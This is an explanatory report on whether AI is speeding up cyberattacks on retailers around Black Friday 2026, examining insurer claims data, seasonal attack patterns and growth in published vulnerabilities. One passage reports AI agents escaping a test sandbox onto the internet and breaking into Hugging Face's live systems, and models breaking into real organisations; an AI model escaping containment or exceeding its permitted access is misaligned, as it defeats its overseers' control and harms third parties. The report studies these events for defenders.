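# AI and the speed of cyberattacks on retailers before Black Friday 2026

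## What insurers reported before Black Friday 2026

On 25 November 2026, two days before Black Friday, Reuters reported that artificial intelligence (AI) was making cyberattacks on retailers faster and more powerful, while retail remained one of the sectors least insured against them. The insurance trade press carried the story the same day, including Claims Journal, which published the full text as *Retailers Face Rising AI Cyberattack Threat Ahead of Black Friday, Many Uninsured* (2026).

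Black Friday, the day after Thanksgiving in the United States, fell on 27 November in 2026, and Cyber Monday fell on the following Monday, 30 November. Retailers in Britain and many other countries now discount heavily on both dates. The accountancy firm PwC expected British shoppers to spend £235 each on Black Friday 2026, and total British spending to reach its highest level since 2022. The two dates open the Christmas season, which retailers call the "golden quarter", as does the consultancy Kroll in *Cyber Risk in UK Retail* (2025).

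The Reuters story is short, but it contains several claims that do not depend on one another:

- November brings shops, leisure companies and hospitality businesses 50% more ransomware attacks than an average month does, according to the claims data of the insurer CFC. (Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's systems so that criminals can demand payment, often combined with theft of data.)
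- AI is speeding up attacks, and the number of vulnerabilities "being exposed" is almost six times higher than a year ago, said Francisco Donoso, chief product and technology officer at Beazley Security. (A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend.)
- AI also improves defences, said Sydonie Williams, head of international cyber risks at the insurer Beazley.
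- Only 43% of small and medium-sized retailers carry cyber insurance, against 81% in financial services and 71% in technology, a comparison that Reuters printed directly after CFC's November figure without naming a source for it.
- Retailers do not generally buy extra cyber insurance for one weekend and concentrate on testing and strengthening their systems, said David Molony, who heads the cyber business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the broker Aon.

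The phrase "faster and more potent" is Reuters's own. Of the people quoted, only Donoso spoke about speed.

### The firms quoted

CFC specialises in insuring small and medium-sized companies (SMEs) against cyberattacks. In June 2026 CFC (2026) announced that it had won an award as the year's best cyber insurer of SMEs, and described its product as insurance combined with security support from the first day of the policy. Its main commercial problem is that too few SMEs carry cyber insurance. In February 2026 CFC (2026) had announced another award, for a campaign "to tackle low cyber uptake among SMEs". Insurance Business' *CFC launches cyber tool to bridge SME protection gap* reported that CFC planned to attach a plain-language review of a firm's cyber threats to every quotation for a smaller client, and expected the reviews to bring brokers new income and lead more firms to buy cover.

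Lindsey Maher, the CFC executive whom Reuters quoted, also promoted that tool. In June 2025, her *Retail attacks* (Maher, 2025) had already drawn lessons for ordinary high-street businesses from a wave of breaches at well-known brands.

Beazley also sells cyber insurance, and its sister business, Beazley Security, helps clients prevent and respond to attacks. Aon is a broker that finds insurance for its clients and earns commissions or fees. All three firms gain when retailers worry about cyberattacks.

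Two articles made similar points in the days before the Reuters story. On 23 November, *A few hours offline could expose a retailer's biggest cyber coverage gap* (Snape, 2026) reported the view of CFC's John Keebler that Black Friday makes the waiting period and the retention in a cyber policy more important. The waiting period is the first hours of an outage, for which the insurer does not pay, and the retention is the part of a loss that the insured company bears itself. The next day, *Retail ranks among least-insured sectors as ransomware attacks peak* (San Jose, 2026) covered the same two themes that Reuters combined on 25 November. CFC probably supplied the material for both themes, though Reuters attributes only the November figure to it.

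None of this makes the figures wrong. An insurer has to count its claims properly to set its prices, and a claim records an event that cost somebody money, whereas many of the "attacks" that security vendors count did not. Some of the people quoted also made points that were unlikely to help sell insurance. Molony, a broker, said that retailers do not top up their cover for a weekend, and Williams balanced the warning about AI by mentioning its benefits for defenders.

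### The systems a retailer depends on

An online order passes through a chain of systems. The website shows a price and checks a stock database. A payment service requests card approval from the customer's bank. A warehouse system then assigns the item to a worker or a machine for picking, and a delivery company collects the parcel. In a shop, the till looks up the price, takes the payment and lowers the stock count.

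If one link fails, the others may keep running to no purpose. A website can go on taking orders that the warehouse can't send, and a shop full of customers and goods can sell very little once its tills stop accepting cards. Many of the links belong to other companies, such as the payment processor, the web host, the wholesaler and the haulier. In a supplier breach, criminals break into one of these companies and can expose the retailer's data or stop its trade without entering the retailer's own network.

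Williams similarly told Reuters that complex supply chains, large stores of card records and a busy season attract criminals to the sector. Thales, a technology company that sells security products, emphasised automation. *How Cybercriminals Are Targeting Retailers' Automated Systems Ahead of Black Friday* (Toneguzzi, 2026) reports its warning that AI-driven bots and attacks on automated systems threatened inventory, payments and order fulfilment. A bot is a program that uses a website automatically, for honest or dishonest ends. Examples include search engine crawlers and programs that buy up scarce stock before people can.

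Retailers prepare for the season mostly with heavy demand in mind, not cyberattacks. They test whether the website can carry the traffic and whether the warehouse can handle the parcels, but extra capacity doesn't make a website harder to break into. Many also impose a change freeze, a period in which they avoid altering their systems, because a faulty update costs far more in the last week of November than in February. The freeze may delay patches, the software updates that remove vulnerabilities. Maher's advice to treat Black Friday as "a resilience exercise as much as a revenue opportunity" addresses this gap in preparation.

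### The stages of an attack

A ransomware attacker usually starts by getting into a system. The attacker may use an exploit, which is a working method of attacking a system through a vulnerability, or log in with stolen credentials, which are the user names, passwords and codes used to verify a user's identity. Attackers often get credentials by social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving access, information or money. For instance, a caller may pretend to be a locked-out employee and ask the help desk for a new password.

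Retailers often do not know where they are vulnerable. *State of Ransomware Retail 2025* (2025), a survey of ransomware victims by the security company Sophos, found that 46% of the retailers blamed the attack partly on a security gap they had not known about. Lack of expertise contributed to 45% of the attacks, the highest rate in any sector surveyed, and lack of protection to 44%.

In the next stage, the intruder spreads to other systems. A single employee's account rarely gives access to the most important ones, so the intruder looks for accounts with wider powers, the databases that hold orders and customer records, and the backups that would let the company recover without paying a ransom. The victim may notice nothing during this stage, although it is the last good chance to stop the attack cheaply.

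The intruders then copy data out of the network, encrypt it so that the company cannot use it, or do both. Encryption has become less common: Sophos found it in 48% of attacks on retailers, the lowest share in five years, down from a peak of 71% in 2023. Of the retailers whose data the attackers encrypted, 29% also had data stolen. In an interview for *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (Hinton, 2026), Max Henderson, who leads incident response at Kroll, said that criminals no longer need encryption at all, and that data theft together with AI has opened the business to people working alone.

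The last stage is extortion, a demand for money to restore systems or keep stolen data private. A victim with good backups can restore its systems without paying, but backups don't stop the attacker from releasing the data.

The Reuters story gives a cost for only one past case, the breach of the American retailer Target during the 2013 holiday season, in which thieves compromised at least 40 million credit cards. Target put its net cumulative expenses at $202 million. Molony was worried about an incident that "interrupts the ability to trade" in peak season. Insurers call the resulting loss business interruption, meaning the lost profit and extra costs when a company cannot trade normally. The Target case supports the claim that a holiday breach can be very expensive. But it was a theft of card data, so it is poor evidence about the cost of interrupted trading, and it is no evidence about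 AI because it happened long before criminals had today's AI models.

"Faster" could mean several things here. Before entry, AI might shorten the search for a vulnerability or the writing of a convincing message to an employee. After entry, it might shorten the spread through the network, especially if the attacker uses an AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools itself to carry out a task of many steps. Or each attack might take as long as before, but the same criminals could manage more of them at once. A retailer would want a different defence in each case, such as quicker patching to protect servers or help desk training to counter persuasive telephone calls. It is unclear from Donoso's comment to Reuters which meaning he intended, although his figure on vulnerabilities suggests the time before entry.

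### Where the figures come from

CFC's 50% figure refers to frequency, which insurers distinguish from severity. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim. The two can move in opposite directions. Insurance Business reported that the average cost of a ransomware incident rose 17% in the first half of 2025 while the overall number of claims fell 53%. A higher number of attacks in November therefore does not establish that a November attack costs more, though that is plausible.

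The 50% figure also does not show whether AI has increased attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that CFC's clients in retail, leisure and hospitality suffer ten ransomware attacks in an average month and 15 in November. If AI doubled the number of attacks in every month, the average would rise to 20 and November's total to 30, which is still 50% higher. AI would change this percentage only if criminals gained more from it in November than in other months, and nobody in the Reuters story suggested that they do. Reuters also did not give the number of claims, the years or the countries behind the percentage. Incidents reported to the British data regulator in 2024 and 2025 had only minor seasonal peaks in retail and manufacturing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fraud Fears But No Breach Spike Expected This Festive Season*.

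Donoso's claim has the opposite limitation, because it is about AI but not about retail. He named no dataset or sector for "almost six times", and it is unclear whether the figure refers to flaws that researchers have found or flaws that companies have left open to attack. Retailers run much of the same software as everyone else, so they would share in any general increase. Other reports from that autumn do describe one. Henderson told Hinton that attacks had increased every month of 2026 and attributed this to AI; Hinton added that Kroll sells incident response and has a commercial interest in the trend. *AI Sharpens Cat-and-Mouse Hacking Battle as Companies Strengthen Defenses* (Sterling, Rhodes and Ersen, 2026), a Reuters article from early November, covered attacks across many industries, from hacked supermarket fridges to a record theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Overwhelmed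 Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reported that some response firms were turning victims away by the end of November. Guy Segal of the Israeli company Sygnia realised on 29 October, when a client in Asia reported a breach, that his firm had reached its limit. A shortage like that would hurt a retailer badly in peak season, but the evidence for it concerns companies in general.

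Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) describes two firsts from the first half of the year: a ransomware operation that ran from start to finish without human control, and an AI model that broke into a working business system on its own. But Resilience, which also sells cyber insurance, recorded no losses among its clients from attack routes specific to AI, such as the manipulation of a company's own AI models or the misuse of AI agents. It traced 85.3% of losses to people who believed a voice, message or request that looked legitimate. These findings conflict less with Donoso than they seem to, because a criminal can use AI to write the message or imitate the voice and the loss will still be recorded as deception. They are, however, evidence against the view that autonomous AI attackers were a main source of losses in early 2026.

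The insurance figures come from a different source, since they describe what companies buy rather than what happens to them. They may originate in research on smaller firms that CFC published in October. *SMEs rank cyber their top risk but misread the threats* (Recamara, 2026) reported from that research that most small businesses did not know that cyber insurance covers human error or provides help after an incident. The 43% figure is high compared with the estimate in *SME cyber insurance uptake stalls everywhere except the US* (Wood, 2026), which is about 10% for smaller firms in most markets and roughly three times that in the United States.

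CFC's November figure is based on claims, so it covers only companies that have a policy. The 57% of smaller retailers without one, who are the main audience for the warning, do not appear in claims data. They may have weaker defences, since insurers often require basic security measures before offering cover, or they may be smaller shops that criminals find less worth attacking. The seasonal rise among them could therefore be larger or smaller than 50%.

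## Why attacks on retailers rise in November

Early ransomware spread by itself and locked whatever computers it could reach. *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data* (Müller and Yannikos, 2026) describes how criminal groups have since turned to breaking into chosen companies by hand and demanding larger ransoms. These groups can also choose when to attack, and the Christmas season gives them several reasons to choose late November.

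### The case for attacking in peak season

A ransomware attacker earns money only if the victim pays, and a retailer has most reason to pay when a day offline costs most. Suppose an online shop makes a profit of £20,000 on an ordinary day and £60,000 on a day in late November, and needs a week to restore its systems from backups. Refusing to pay would cost the shop £140,000 in February and £420,000 in November. If paying would bring the systems back at once (which is far from certain), the shop would refuse a demand for £250,000 in February but might well accept it in November, though the attack takes the same work in both months.

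Real sales are concentrated in much the same way. According to Intel 471's *Key Cyber Threats Facing the Retail Sector this Holiday Season* (2025), the software company Adobe expected Americans to spend $253.4 billion online in November and December 2025. It expected $43.7 billion of that, or 17%, to be spent in "Cyber Week", which is about a tenth of the period. An attack in that week can also disrupt the rest of the season. The company that runs IKEA's stores in Greece, Cyprus, Bulgaria and Romania lost €15 million in sales after an attack around Black Friday 2024 and did not finish restoring its systems until the following March, according to Trossell's *Black Friday Cyber-Attack Claims To "Remain Stable"* (2025).

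The holiday shopping peak is getting longer, though. *Black Friday, Cyber Monday shopping projected to slip* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports that 60% of American consumers had begun their holiday shopping by the start of November, up from 56% before the pandemic, so attackers don't have to strike on one particular weekend to find a desperate retailer.

This reasoning also applies mainly to attacks that stop trade. A thief who has only copied customer records can make much the same threat in February as in November, so the time of year should matter less as criminals rely more on stolen data and less on encryption. Even so, one of the bluntest threats of the 2025 season was about data. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had posted on the messaging service Telegram, telling incident responders to watch their logs over the holidays until January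 because it was coming for customer databases. The post was a boast, but the group had noticed that security staff take time off over the holidays.

Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) found that 78% of surveyed companies with a security operations centre, the team that watches a network for intruders, cut the centre's staff by at least half at weekends and on holidays, and 6% left it empty. Among respondents whose companies had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year, 52% said that it came on a weekend or holiday. Weekends and ten public holidays make up about 31% of the days in a year, so 52% is well above the share expected if attacks were spread evenly across the year.

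The survey covered 1,500 IT and security professionals, according to IAPP's *Thought for the week*, but it is weaker evidence about shops because none of its eight industries was retail. Nearly half of the companies that cut security staffing on weekends and holidays said they did so because they were closed, whereas retailers are open then and at their busiest. The share of attacks on weekends and holidays had also fallen from the year before. Respondents said 60% of attacks followed a merger, stock market listing, round of layoffs or similar event, which suggests that attackers benefit from any kind of distraction. Semperis also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells protection for the systems that control logins.

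Heavy traffic can hide an intruder even from a full team. Security software looks for unusual behaviour, such as a burst of failed logins or a large transfer of data. In late November, thousands of genuine customers mistype old passwords, and every system moves more data than usual. ITWeb's *Black Friday 2025* (2025), drawing on Sophos research, warns that password attacks, movement between systems and data theft can all blend into this activity. It adds that seasonal workers often share credentials or use systems they don't know well. A shared login makes it harder to tell who did what, and a help desk dealing with dozens of new starters is unlikely to recognise an impostor. Both effects are plausible but hard to measure, because undetected intrusions aren't counted until they are discovered.

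Many retailers freeze changes to their systems from mid-November, as ITWeb notes, and criminals know it. If a retailer stopped all changes on 15 November and resumed them in early January, a vulnerability announced on 16 November would stay unpatched for about seven weeks, unless the retailer made an exception for urgent patches. This problem is much older than today's AI tools. Verisk's *Why this holiday sales season could be a blockbuster for cyber risks* cites a December 2011 article called "The Dangers of the Holiday Freeze".

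The freeze mainly helps attackers who exploit unpatched vulnerabilities. In the 2025 survey by Sophos, 361 respondents from retail companies traced 30% of attacks to exploited vulnerabilities, the most common technical cause. A year later, Sophos (2026) traced 18% of attacks across all industries to them, down 14 percentage points, while malicious emails and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up credentials or other information) together started half of all attacks. A delayed patch makes little difference to attacks that begin this way. A freeze that begins in mid-November also can't explain break-ins earlier that month, and its effects should be worst in December and early January, after unpatched flaws have piled up.

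### What a 50% rise means

CFC's 50% figure, which Claims Journal published, means that November has 50% more ransomware attacks than an average month. If a group of companies suffers 12 attacks a year, the monthly average is one and November has 1.5. That is 12.5% of the year's total, compared with 8.3% if attacks were spread evenly. The other 11 months average about 0.95 attacks each, so November is about 57% above them. This gap is wider than 50% because the monthly average includes November. If CFC left November out of its average, the gap is exactly 50% and November's share is 12%.

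On either reading, about seven in eight attacks happen outside November, so a retailer that took extra care only in that month would be preparing for a small part of its yearly risk.

The reliability of the figure depends on the number of claims used to calculate it. If the group made 120 claims in a single year, November would have 15 instead of ten. If claims arrived at random, November would have about an 8% chance of reaching 15, and the chance of at least one month reaching it would be roughly two in three. With 1,200 claims, a November of 150 instead of 100 would almost certainly be a real effect. CFC may have pooled several years, so the larger number is possible.

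The group also includes more than retailers. Hotels, restaurants and leisure companies are busy before Christmas too, with office parties and holiday bookings. If they accounted for half of the claims, and their claims doubled while retailers' claims stayed flat, the total would still rise by 50%. The rise could equally have been steeper among retailers. CFC's clients are not a random sample even of insured companies, because CFC concentrates on smaller ones.

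### What other insurers and researchers have counted

Older data from Chubb, covering only retail, showed that businesses of all types and sizes typically had 35% more cyber claims during the holiday season. CFC also found an increase, but the sizes of the two increases are not comparable because Chubb counted all cyber claims over a season, while CFC counted only ransomware in a single month.

In September 2025, Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* (2025) forecast about 700 claims for the year, roughly the same as the year before, with an uptick from Black Friday to the end of December. Allianz had received around 300 claims in the first half, so its forecast implied about 400 in the second, a third more. But those numbers are rounded and cover every industry, and Allianz did not break the increase down by month. Retailers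 were also attacked often outside the holiday season, and Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) ranks them first among the industries attacked in the first half of 2025.

Müller and Yannikos collected a much larger record, 27,629 posts from the leak sites where 325 ransomware groups named their victims and threatened to publish stolen data. They compared each month with the average for its own year so that the general growth of ransomware would not distort the pattern. October, November and December were above average, with December the highest, and January was below average.

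Most of those victims were not retailers, so Christmas shopping can't be the main reason for the pattern. Thin staffing over the holidays would fit better, since it affects every industry. An earlier study of 226 incidents in Arab countries found no seasonal pattern, but that sample is small, and Christmas matters less to business in most of the region.

In the same data, groups posted only about half as many victims on a weekend day as on a weekday. This does not necessarily contradict Semperis, because a criminal can lock a network on a Saturday night, when nobody is watching, and post the victim's name on Tuesday.

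A drop in one group's ransomware attacks can hide a rise in attacks by other groups. NCC Group (2025), a security company, tracked 594 ransomware attacks worldwide in October 2025, 41% more than in September. In November it tracked 583, 2% fewer than in October, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. One group, Qilin, accounted for 29% of the attacks in October and 17% in November, so its attacks fell from about 172 to about 99. Attacks by all other groups combined rose 15%, from about 422 to about 484.

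A single campaign can have a similar effect. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the group CL0P used a previously unknown vulnerability in Oracle's business software to steal data from many companies in late 2025. It was CL0P's fifth campaign of this type, and the first was in Q1 2021. The timing of these campaigns probably depends more on when the group obtains an exploit than on the holiday shopping season.

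Attacks on retailers may have peaked early in 2025. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2025) found that they roughly doubled between September and October, while attacks on manufacturers rose by only 9%. BlackFog's *The State Of Ransomware November 2025* (2025) noted a further rise in retail, though it counted only 84 publicly disclosed incidents across all industries.

The best evidence against a November peak comes from Britain. The security company Huntsman Security analysed 1,381 incidents that retailers and manufacturers reported to the data regulator between July 2024 and June 2025. SecurityBrief UK's *UK retail cyber attacks spread evenly, not linked to key events* (2025) puts 26% of these incidents in the final quarter of 2024 and 28% in the spring quarter of 2025, which included the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. Piers Wilson of Huntsman argued that criminals are opportunists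 who may have more success when a company is off guard than when it is on full alert for Black Friday.

However, quarterly figures can't test CFC's claim precisely. If November were busier by as much as CFC claims and the other 11 months were equal, the final quarter would hold about 28% of the year's attacks instead of 25%. A result of 26% is too close to both to show which is right. The longer record fits the claim less well, because the final quarter accounted for only 22% of more than 6,400 incidents since 2019. The difference is more likely to come from what the British figures cover than from late reporting. They include manufacturers and many kinds of data incident besides ransomware, so they could hide a rise in ransomware against shops. Late reporting might shift some cases into the new year, but the first quarter had only 26% of incidents. Retailers took 78 days on average to identify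 and report a breach, so one that began on Black Friday would typically reach the regulator in mid-February.

### Attempts, break-ins and claims

The largest seasonal increases are in counts of attempted attacks. Business Weekly's *Black Friday triggers massive increase in retail cyber scam attempts* (2024) reported that phishing with a Black Friday theme was 692% higher in the last week of November 2024 than near the start of the month, according to the security company Darktrace. Messages with this theme naturally become more common as the day approaches. Many impersonate a shop to deceive its customers, and most never lead to a break-in.

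Retailers also report a lot of fraud. In *2025 Holiday Season Cyber Threat Trends* (2025), RH-ISAC, the body through which American retail and hospitality companies share warnings, named fraud as the threat most likely to grow with holiday shopping. It expected ransomware to continue but did not single it out. RH-ISAC's *Intelligence Trends Summary* for the last three months of 2025 lists fraud, social engineering and malware as the threats members reported most.

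Claims have a different bias, because a company claims only when its loss is large enough. If an intruder takes down a shop's website for a day in February, the loss might be smaller than the retention, and the owner would have little reason to claim. The same outage in November might cost three times as much and lead to a claim. Insurers could therefore see claims peak in November even if criminals broke into the same number of shops every month. This effect is probably weaker for ransomware than for minor incidents, since few ransomware victims have small losses.

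Attacks are also hard to date. Allianz Commercial describes a surge in brokers who specialise in selling access to company networks, and SOCRadar's *Holiday Shopping Cyber Threats 2025* (2025) lists them among the season's threats. A broker might steal an employee's password in early October and sell it two weeks later to a ransomware group, which then waits until Black Friday to lock the systems. A researcher who counts break-ins would date this attack to October. An insurer would probably date it to November, and the victim's name might appear on a leak site in December, after negotiations fail. CFC did not explain which date it uses. If it counts from the ransom demand, some of its November attacks began before the freeze and the crowds, and a retailer that starts looking for intruders in the week of Black Friday may be too late.

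### Whether AI has enlarged the November peak

None of these studies shows that the November peak has grown since AI tools spread. Testing that would require comparing November's share of attacks year by year, using the same definitions. CFC gave one percentage without any years. Müller and Yannikos combined posts from 2019 to early 2026 into one seasonal pattern, which would hide any change over that period. In the British data, the final quarter's share was higher in 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, but Huntsman considered the recent seasonal differences to be within the margin of error.

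Kasada, which sells protection against bots, predicted in RH-ISAC's report that account takeovers, in which criminals log in to real customers' accounts, would rise more steeply during the 2025 holidays than in 2024, partly because criminals were adopting AI. It expected the risk to be greatest in the week before Black Friday, when criminals would take over accounts to use on the main shopping days.

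## How AI speeds up the search for software flaws and their use

A retailer that freezes its systems in mid-November risks being attacked through a newly announced vulnerability before January. The risk depends on how long attackers take to turn a flaw into an attack. AI is shortening some parts of that process, but most published figures don't separate its effects from those of other causes.

### Finding and reporting a flaw

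Large programs contain mistakes that nobody has noticed, and some of them are vulnerabilities. Researchers traditionally find these by reading the program's code or feeding it faulty input until something breaks. Both methods take patience and a skill that few people have. An AI model can read far more code than a person, identify likely mistakes and run tests to check them. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), published by APNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber as far faster at this than people working alone. With AI's help, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, can find and fix hundreds of flaws in a single release cycle.

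Mythos drew most of the attention in 2026. Anthropic shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing and released a public version, Fable, on 1 July. But by 9 November the security company VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with only 442 published vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's count (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck nevertheless thinks AI-assisted searching is behind most of the increase. If he is right, most of the rise comes from many researchers and companies using whatever models they can get.

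Some of the models' findings are wrong. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on. He accepted only one of the five curl vulnerabilities that Mythos reported as confirmed, according to AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026). Five findings from one program are a very small sample, but each false report still takes a maintainer time to check.

Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 are stronger evidence of what the best models can do. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) for the third quarter says that OpenAI tested a group of AI agents, with their safety restrictions removed, on a set of hacking exercises. By OpenAI's account, the agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to solve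 one difficult exercise. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations earlier in the year. These agents found and used flaws in real organisations' systems, so the ability is not limited to laboratory tests. Criminals may not have models this strong without restrictions, though.

An honest researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately. The maker checks the report, writes a patch and announces the flaw and the patch together, and the flaw is numbered in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). AI has made this stage harder because people still have to do much of the checking. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) calls human capacity the bottleneck and says a dip in published flaws often means people were on holiday or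 ill.

The strain affects organisations across the industry. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) for the second quarter describes how the US standards agency NIST no longer adds its own analysis to every new entry, and how HackerOne paused a programme that paid people for reporting flaws in widely shared software. Since 26 October, Stenberg's project has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that more people will help fix them. Criminals can also read those reports before a patch exists, but Stenberg still takes reports of serious flaws in private.

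### The race that a patch starts

A patch protects only the companies that install it, and it can help criminals attack the rest. Anyone can compare the program before and after the update, and the changes usually show where the flaw is. A skilled person can then work out how to exploit it. One criminal with a working exploit can try it on thousands of shops, while each shop has to install the patch itself.

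Comparing two versions of a program is slow, technical reading that suits AI models well. Beazley Security has tracked criminals who study patches this way, and Google's threat researchers suspect that criminals are using AI to automate it, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. The researchers think criminals may find this easier than using AI to discover zero-days, which are flaws exploited before the software's maker knows about them. Google attributed the growth in exploitation in 2026 mainly to the rapid use of high-risk flaws, not to a flood of zero-days. This is partly good news for retailers, since known flaws have patches, but it is bad news for those that have just frozen changes to their systems.

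AI can also speed up writing the exploit and its accompanying code, which is mostly trial and error. The security firm Sysdig studied a ransomware campaign, JADEPUFFER, that it believes an AI model ran from start to finish. The attacking program corrected failed code and tried again in less than 60 seconds. But speed helps only if the code works. Dragos, another security firm, found that malicious software aimed at Israeli water plants was full of logical errors, probably because an AI model had invented parts of it. Beazley Security concluded from this case that attackers still need enough expertise to notice and fix such mistakes.

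Several companies have measured how long the whole race takes, and their answers are far apart:

- VulnCheck found a median of 120 days between the publication of a vulnerability and its exploitation in 2025, and 80 days in the first half of 2026.
- Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026, according to Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*.
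- CrowdStrike looked at attacks for which somebody had published a proof of concept, meaning code that demonstrates the flaw. It found that 88% of them began within 48 hours of that code's publication.

These results can all be true because the companies measured different things. VulnCheck's median covers both serious and minor flaws, including obscure ones that attackers start exploiting months later. Rapid7 looked only at high-severity flaws, which criminals want most. CrowdStrike measured from the release of demonstration code, which may come weeks after a flaw is announced. None of the three counted the many flaws that nobody exploits.

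VulnCheck's figures are the best of the three for judging change, because they apply one measure to two periods. They show the delay shrinking by a third, but part of that drop may not be real if VulnCheck groups vulnerabilities by publication date. A flaw published in March 2026 and first attacked in December would then be missing from the 2026 figure, and the cases left out this way are always the slow ones. The figures also don't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as better-organised criminals or researchers who publish demonstration code sooner.

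Two cases from 2026 show how soon attacks can follow the disclosure of a flaw. In October, attackers began targeting a critical flaw in remote-access equipment made by the security company SonicWall two days after its disclosure, and researchers detected 135 attempts (Cerrudo, 2026, *Critical SonicWall Flaw Targeted Just Two Days After Disclosure*). In July, WordPress's developers announced a flaw in the software, which many small online shops use, that scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had listed it as exploited by 21 July, according to SANS (2026), a security training organisation.

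For the seven-week freeze described earlier, the flaws that attackers exploit fastest matter more than the median. A critical flaw in a retailer's website or remote-access system could be under attack before the first weekend, even though VulnCheck's median of 80 days implies that at least half of the flaws attackers eventually exploit would still be unexploited when the freeze ended. In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and to check whether an intruder had already used them. The order doesn't apply to retailers, but it suggests how little time CISA thinks there is.

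### What "almost six times" probably counts

The obvious place to look for Donoso's figure is the quarterly reports of his employer, Beazley Security, which count newly published vulnerabilities. The totals have risen steeply, but not sixfold:

| Quarter | Newly published vulnerabilities | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | over 11,700 | little change |
| Q4 2025 | 12,800 | +9% |
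| Q1 2026 | about 15,200 | +18.5% |
| Q2 2026 | over 20,700 | +36% |
| Q3 2026 | 36,962 | +79% |

The first figure comes from Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2025) and the second from Actuarial Post's *Sharp uptick in cybercriminals publicly posting stolen data*. The figure for early 2026 follows from Beazley Security's growth rate. The total for the third quarter of 2026 is 3.2 times the total a year earlier.

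Including the weeks between the end of that quarter and Donoso's comment still leaves a gap. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 vulnerabilities for 2026 by the morning of 14 November. Subtracting the total for the first three quarters leaves about 24,800 for the six weeks after September, or roughly 560 a day. That is about four times the daily rate in the last quarter of 2025.

Donoso may have meant only dangerous vulnerabilities. Beazley Security separately counts "high-risk" vulnerabilities, which attackers could exploit remotely and which could do harm if left unpatched. It counted nearly 1,800 in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 5,600 in the second quarter of 2026. If that number then grew as fast as the total number of vulnerabilities, it reached about 10,000 in the third quarter of 2026, or 5.6 times the number a year before. This would fit "almost six times", but Donoso may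 instead have meant flaws that companies leave open to attack.

Even if the inference is right, the figure depends heavily on what counts as dangerous. The share of vulnerabilities rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown, according to Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026). If the total doubled over the same period, the number of critical vulnerabilities stayed about the same. On Beazley Security's broader definition, the high-risk share rose from about 15% in the third quarter of 2025 to 27% in the second quarter of 2026. A retailer could therefore read that the danger has multiplied or that it has hardly changed, depending on the source, even though both claims are based on the same public list.

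Public counts show that the total has at least doubled. VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities by 13 November. CVE.ICU's count is slightly lower but still more than twice the 48,150 it recorded for all of 2025. In mid-2026 FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, forecast about 66,000 for the whole year, but the actual count passed that before the end of September.

Some of the growth has nothing to do with AI. APNIC also points to organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished flaws, more reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the growth of software. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks public data on vulnerabilities, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers themselves. At least one change lowers the count, because the network equipment maker Cisco has started to put several flaws under a single number. But backlogs and new rules can't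 easily explain why the quarterly total nearly doubled between spring and summer. Microsoft's monthly releases are a clearer sign of AI's effect. They fixed about 100 flaws on average before June 2026, and October's covered 1,415.

### Published flaws and exploited flaws

Most of these vulnerabilities never cause a loss. Attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 in October, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Talos, Cisco's research unit, reported that the number of published vulnerabilities grew 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of flaws confirmed in attacks grew 37%. It expects the rise in published vulnerabilities to level off once AI models have worked through old code.

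Other counts of exploited flaws have also risen. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found 324 additions to CISA's catalogue by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it counted for 2025. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. VulnCheck's much wider catalogue had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November. VulnCheck puts the exploited share of all vulnerabilities at a steady 1.4% or so, which means that a doubling of the total also doubles the number exploited.

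For a retailer, the increase is probably in that range, from a third more to twice as many. That is serious for a single year, but much smaller than a sixfold increase. Zero Day Clock warns against dividing exploited flaws by published ones, because the published total partly reflects who is allowed to assign them numbers. Counts of exploited flaws also leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

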